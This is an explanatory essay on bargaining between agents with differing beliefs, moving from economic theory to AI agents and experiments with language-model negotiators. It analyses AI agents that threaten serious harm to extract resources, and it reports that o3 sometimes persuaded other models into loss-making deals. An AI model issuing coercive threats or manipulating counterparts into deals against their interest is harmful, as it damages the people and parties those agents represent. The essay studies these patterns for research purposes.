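The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* gives an example in which the buyer's value $v$ and the seller's cost $c$ are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. The parties should trade whenever $v$ exceeds $c$. If they always did, their total gain would average 1/6 of a dollar, or about 17 cents.

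A buyer with a high value can pretend to have a lower one, so an efficient procedure has to reward it for being honest. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value $v$ gets the good with probability $v$. Its average gain therefore has to rise at the rate $v$ as its value rises, so the gain must be at least $v^2/2$. Averaged over all buyers, this is 1/6. By the same argument, the seller also needs 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the other 1/6.

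Without that subsidy, some trades that would benefit both sides don't happen. Suppose the buyer and seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the best equilibrium, each shades its price in its own favour, and they trade only if $v$ is at least 25 cents above $c$. Their combined gain averages about 14 cents, or 84 per cent of what is available. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure without a subsidy does better in this example.

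The theorem also assumes a common prior, meaning that the buyer and seller agree on how likely each value and each cost was. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), which models how groups reach binding agreements, makes a similar assumption and concedes that common beliefs are a lot to expect of independently designed agents.

A seller with a mistaken prior can make fewer deals if it overestimates the buyer's value, or more if it underestimates it. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 cents and it names a single price, which the buyer can take or leave. If the seller correctly thinks that the buyer's value is between 0 and $1, it does best to ask for 70 cents, and 30 per cent of buyers accept. If it thinks the value is between 50 cents and $1.50, it asks for 95 cents and only 5 per cent accept. If it thinks the value is between 0 and 80 cents, it asks for 60 cents and 40 per cent accept.

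### Optimism about the outcome

Suppose a carmaker and its supplier disagree about who should pay for a $100 million recall. The carmaker's agent, A, thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a court would make the supplier pay. The supplier's agent, B, puts the chance at 40 per cent. A trial would cost each side $10 million. A expects to net $60 million from a trial, so it will not settle for less. B expects a trial to cost it $50 million, so it will not pay more than that to settle. They go to court, although settling would have saved them a combined $20 million in trial costs.

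Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, a survey of this research, gives the general condition. If the sum in dispute is $J$ and the trial costs are $c_A$ and $c_B$, no fixed settlement satisfies both sides when

$$p_A - p_B > \frac{c_A + c_B}{J}.$$

Here the difference is 0.3, but the costs are only 0.2 of the sum in dispute. Neither agent is hiding anything, and each may know exactly what the other believes.

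Optimistic agents may agree at once when they are optimistic about their own position in later rounds of bargaining, rather than about what a court will do. *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) shows this with two agents who divide a shrinking sum of money. Each day, one of them is picked at random to make an offer, and the other accepts or rejects it. Each agent is certain that it will make all the future offers, and knows that the other is certain of the same about itself.

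Suppose two agents are bargaining over a sum that is worth a dollar today, 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Whoever makes the last offer can keep everything, and each agent is sure it will make that offer, so each expects 70 cents tomorrow. A dollar is not enough to give both of them that much today, so they wait. Now suppose the talks can last four days, with the sum falling by 30 per cent each day.

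| Day | Sum to divide | What each agent expects if the talks get this far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3 cents | It makes the offer and keeps everything |
| 2 | 49 cents | No deal, because each is holding out for 34.3 cents |
| 1 | 70 cents | It makes the offer, gives the other 34.3 cents and keeps 35.7 |
| 0 | $1 | A deal, because each expects only 35.7 cents from waiting |

The agents are as optimistic as before, but they agree on the first day. Their optimism about days 2 and 3 would waste most of the money, so on day 1 they have little to hope for from waiting. Yildiz proves that agents agree immediately if it is common knowledge that they will stay optimistic for long enough. The result requires that their beliefs not change much during bargaining, and it does not cover optimism about what a party could get by walking away, which can still make that party wait. If a deadline is close, optimistic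 agents may hold out until the last minute and lose about half of what they were dividing.

Delay returns when agents learn as they bargain. In Yildiz (2004), *Waiting to Persuade*, each agent treats its chance of making the next offer as fixed but unknown, and updates its estimate by watching who gets to make offers. An optimistic agent expects these observations to persuade the other agent, so it has a reason to wait. Kartik, Lee and Suen's result that both sides of a debate want more evidence rests on the same reasoning.

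Suppose each agent starts out thinking that it has an 80 per cent chance of making any given offer, and holds this view about as firmly as if it had already watched ten rounds. The dollar loses 1 per cent of its value per round. Working backwards through Yildiz's equations shows that the agents let eleven rounds pass before they settle, by which time the dollar is worth just under 90 cents. Both know this from the start. When they settle, their estimates still add up to 129 per cent, so they still disagree about who is stronger. They settle because learning has slowed so much that neither expects to change the other's mind soon enough to justify waiting. If their initial opinions had been as firm as a hundred rounds of watching would make them, they would have agreed at once.

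An agent may also wait because it expects to learn something the other agent will not, as the buyer did in Acemoglu and colleagues' asset example.

AI agents can exchange offers within seconds, so they may lose very little in each round. In Yildiz's model, a smaller loss per round leads to more rounds before agreement but a smaller total loss. If the dollar lost only 0.01 per cent per round, the same two agents would settle in fewer than 245 rounds and lose less than 2.5 cents. Delay should therefore matter mainly when rounds are slow, for example because a person has to approve every offer.

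Developers may still have a reason to build optimistic agents. In the 2003 model, an agent's payoff rises with its own optimism because the other side has to offer more to satisfy it. Yildiz adds that if beliefs were not common knowledge, agents would try to build a reputation for optimism, which would probably itself cause delays.

### A threat that both sides misjudge

The agents in Yildiz's models know each other's beliefs. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, describes what can go wrong when agents do not. One agent threatens another with serious harm unless it hands over resources, and the target cannot tell whether the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat or is bluffing.

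Suppose the target loses 4 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. The target should give in only if it assigns a probability above 0.4 to the threatener being committed. A threatener that can commit itself does so only if it expects the target to give in, because carrying out the threat hurts the threatener too. To predict the target's response, the threatener needs to know what probability the target will use. If it assumes the target shares its prior, there are four cases to compare.

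| Probability the threatener uses | Probability the target uses | What happens | Cost to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | The threatener makes the threat and the target gives in | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | The threatener makes no threat | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | The threatener makes no threat | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | The threatener makes the threat, the target refuses and the threatener carries it out | 10 |

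In the last case, the target expects to lose only 2 on average by refusing, so refusing is reasonable given its prior, just as the threat was reasonable given the threatener's. They still get the outcome that is worst for everyone. This never happens when both agents use the same probability, whatever it is.

Clifton calls the task of making the agents' priors match the *prior selection problem*. Many priors may be reasonable for an agent whose beliefs are a complicated property of a neural network. Observing the agent may not narrow them down, because past behaviour can fit several motives, as in the ultimatum game. Agents that agree on every probability can still disagree about what is fair. In one of Clifton's repeated games, taking turns gives the two players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5, while another pattern gives each about 0.9. If one developer trains its agent to expect the first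 arrangement and another developer trains its agent to expect the second, each agent may punish the other for breaking a rule that the other never accepted.

Developers could avoid both problems by building one agent together. Clifton thinks this may be unrealistic, and suggests that they agree only on a procedure for the most dangerous encounters. The developers could choose a measure of how well a probability fits the data that both agents have seen, and have both agents use the probability that fits best. Suppose the shared record contains 20 similar threats, and the threatener turned out to be committed in six. If the measure is squared error, the best fit is 0.3, so both agents use that probability and there is no threat.

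The agents could not simply average the probabilities they report, because the target has a reason to understate its own. In the example, honest reports average 0.4, which makes the target indifferent. If it reported 0.1 instead of 0.2, the average would fall to 0.35 and it could safely refuse. A fixed rule prevents this, but developers would still have to agree on which past threats count as similar. A company that expects its agents to be targets would prefer a rule that tends to produce low probabilities.

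In the discussion below Clifton's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the real problem is uncertainty about who one's partner is, because the right move depends on how the other agent will behave, and the choice of prior is only one part of that. Shah also pointed out that developers who can coordinate well enough to match their agents' priors could just deploy a single agent. Clifton agreed that knowing one's partner is important, but replied that developers can at least arrange for their agents to know each other, even if they build them separately.

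The threat example supports Shah. If the threatener had known that the target would use 0.2, it would not have made the threat, and the difference between their priors would have done no harm. Partial knowledge helps less. Suppose the threatener gains 4 if a threat succeeds and loses 6 if it carries one out. It will then make the threat whenever it is more than 60 per cent sure that the target will give in, so even if its probabilities are accurate, targets could refuse almost 40 per cent of its threats.

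But in the recall dispute, A and B knew each other's probabilities and still went to court, because they disagreed about how the judge would rule. To avoid that, they would have needed either the same prior or a better contract.

### Contracts that depend on what happens

A *contingent contract* is an agreement whose terms depend on what the parties later observe. Suppose a supplier owns a factory that will earn it $100 million if a new car sells well and nothing if it does not. The carmaker could run the factory better and would earn $120 million in the same case. The supplier gives the car a 70 per cent chance of selling well, so it values the factory at $70 million. The carmaker gives it a 40 per cent chance, so it values the factory at $48 million. They cannot agree on a fixed price, even though the carmaker should own the factory whichever estimate is right.

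They can solve this by making the whole price depend on sales. If the carmaker pays $110 million when the car sells well and nothing otherwise, each of them gains $10 million in the good case and loses nothing in the bad one, so they no longer need to agree on how likely the good case is. This contract also passes the no-betting test that Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed for trades between people with different beliefs, because both parties gain under any shared probability of good sales above zero.

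Other contingent contracts work only because the parties disagree. In the recall dispute, A and B might each pay $0.5 million for an engineer's report that both expect to reach the same conclusion as the court. If they agree that the supplier will pay $100 million when the report finds it at fault and nothing otherwise, A expects to receive $69.5 million and B expects to lose $40.5 million. By its own estimate, each does $9.5 million better than at trial. They are still making a very large bet, but together they save $19 million in costs. Yildiz's survey mentions a similar arrangement in real lawsuits, where the parties agree in advance on a high payment if the defendant loses and a low one if the defendant wins. They still go to court, so they keep their bet on the verdict but limit how much they can lose.

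In *Bargaining over Risky Assets* (2002), Yildiz shows that contracts of this kind can remove the reason for delay. In one example, two risk-averse agents each own an asset, and each is sure that tomorrow's news will favour its own. If they can only trade shares in the assets, they wait for the news, and their expected utilities are 4 and about 4.24. If they can also agree that whoever the news favours gets both assets, they sign today, and each has an expected utility of 4.5. More generally, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium if the agents can write contracts on everything they disagree about, they take turns making offers, and each offer expires at once. Earlier explanations of delay through optimism assumed, often implicitly, that the parties could not make side bets.

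Side bets can help with the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. In the textbook example, an efficient procedure without outside money does exist if taking part is compulsory, but a buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a cost of $1 then each lose about 8 cents on average. Suppose the two also disagree about an unrelated event, with one giving it a probability of 70 per cent and the other 40 per cent. A bet with 56 cents at stake, priced halfway between their valuations, gives each an expected gain of 8 cents. If they can make that bet only as part of the procedure, everyone is willing to take part. The bet brings in no outside money, so one party will end up subsidising the other, but each expects to receive the subsidy.

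### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Two companies might agree to share one AI system for years, during which it would make decisions for both that nobody can list in advance. If the companies have a common prior, then by a theorem of Harsanyi's, an efficient system should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that this fails when the companies' priors differ. Critch's earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), also concerns shifting priorities.

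In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but a robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities cannot follow it, because it either always splits the cake or favours the same person whatever the colour.

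In the general result, the weight on each party changes according to how well its beliefs predicted what the system observed. If A and B have weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, and they gave an observation $o$ the probabilities $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$, A's new weight is

$$\frac{w_A P_A(o)}{w_A P_A(o) + w_B P_B(o)}.$$

If A and B start with equal weights, and A gave an observation probability 0.8 while B gave it 0.2, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If A then gives the next observation probability 0.5 and B gives it 0.9, the weights become about 0.69 and 0.31. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, but the weights measure how much the system serves each party, not how likely each party is to be right.

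The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy maximises $w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B]$ for some starting weights, where each party's expected utility is calculated from its own beliefs. Each expectation is a sum over possible observations of the party's expected utility given that observation, multiplied by the probability the party assigned to it. So after observing $o$, the policy weights A's expected utility by $w_A P_A(o)$ and B's by $w_B P_B(o)$.

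A small disagreement may not change what the robot does, because the robot gives the whole cake to one person only when that person's weight is above two thirds. If Alice were 60 per cent sure of red and Bob 60 per cent sure of green, the weights would move only to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would split the cake whatever its colour.

Each party has good reason to accept such a system in advance. Suppose A assigns two possible observations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while B assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. If both parties' weights start at 0.5, each expects its own to rise to 0.68 on average. They cannot both be right. Anyone who objects to bets based on different beliefs has the same objection here, since the total utility from the cake is 30 under the bet and 40 under the split.

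Critch and Russell also assume that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge when they set up the system, so that each has already taken the other's opinion into account. Two companies would first have to share what they know, since otherwise they might bet on a disagreement that a conversation would have resolved.

The agreement is harder to keep than to sign. Critch and Russell note that their result helps only if the parties still uphold the contract after its implicit bets have come out. If ten observations in a row each favour A by 0.8 to 0.2, B's weight falls to about one in a million. B then owns half of a system that does almost nothing for it, and would gain by withdrawing its data, money or permission. B may also have changed its mind about the world, but that doesn't change its weight, because the weights reflect a bet that B has already lost.

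The parties can plan for this by betting less. Suppose Alice or Bob could always break the agreement after seeing the cake and secure a utility of 10. The robot could then toss a coin to decide whether to give the winner the whole cake or split it. On average the winner gets 25 and the loser gets 10, so the loser has no reason to break the agreement before the toss. In advance each expects 23.5, which is less than the 27 from the full bet but more than the 20 from always splitting the cake. An enforceable contract would let them keep the full bet. But there may be no court to enforce one between countries that share a powerful AI system, which is the case that motivated Critch.

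### Negotiations between models from different developers

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. A buyer and a seller bargained over how many units the buyer would order and how much it would pay in total. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The models took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and later agreements were worth less.

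Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with a copy of themselves and reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal Bayesian players. The companies' strongest models in the study also negotiated with one another 1,440 times and reached agreement every time. How they divided the gains depended heavily on which model was selling.

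| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini 3 Pro | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 59.1% |

These differences are probably not due to different priors about demand, because the prompt gave the seller a 50 per cent probability for each level. Sellers who made the opening offer proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint of 60, so they seem to have used the stated probability. The prompt also told both sides how much each would lose from delay. Liang and Xu varied the seller's stated probability between 30 and 70 per cent in 1,080 further negotiations, and the broad pattern held.

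The rest could be due to skill, bargaining style or beliefs about the other model. Gemini 3 Pro typically claimed 82 to 92 per cent of the gains in its first offer, while GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its costs. Skill clearly matters between models from the same company. A GPT-5.2 seller gave up 35.2 per cent of the gains to a GPT-5-mini buyer, but a GPT-5-mini seller gave up 52.3 per cent to a GPT-5.2 buyer. Gemini's high first offers could also reflect a belief that other models give way easily, the kind of belief about bargaining power that Yildiz studied. The delay between copies of the same model doesn't rule out optimism either, since each copy can expect to do well in its own role.

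*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting. Five models from 2025 or earlier bargained over the prices of real products, and each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings covered the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side knew the most it could pay or the least it could accept, but not the other side's limit. A deal could benefit both sides on only 400 of the products. The models could look up past prices, which gave them some basis for guessing the other side's limit.

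When a good deal was possible, average deal rates ranged from 86 to 98 per cent across models and roles. OpenAI's o3 did best, taking 47 per cent of the gains as a buyer and 77 per cent as a seller, and it closed the most deals in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer, taking 24 per cent of the gains and having the lowest deal rate. When no good deal was possible, o3 sometimes talked the other side into a bad one. GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss in 11.5 per cent of those negotiations.

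When o3 opened at three times the minimum, it may have expected buyers to have high limits, or it may have been using a high opening as a tactic, which the prompt recommended to every model. Bergemann and colleagues measured prices, concessions and deals, but not what each model believed about the other side's limit. So neither experiment separates differences in belief from differences in skill.

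A follow-up could do so by having pairs of models bargain twice over the same products, once with a stated distribution for the other side's limit and once without it. Each model would be asked for its estimate of that limit before the first offer. If pairs from different developers lost more deals than pairs of copies only when they had to supply their own estimates, different priors would be the likely cause. Researchers could also give the buyer and seller different distributions to see whether the models hold out, as Yildiz's theory predicts, or find a contingent contract.

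Training for negotiation may itself create different priors. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then had them practise against GPT-4.1. The first stage roughly doubled their share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. The practice recovered deals but lost some of those gains. A model that has practised only against GPT-4.1 may start its next negotiation expecting its counterpart to concede the way GPT-4.1 does, while the counterpart has learned its expectations from a different opponent.
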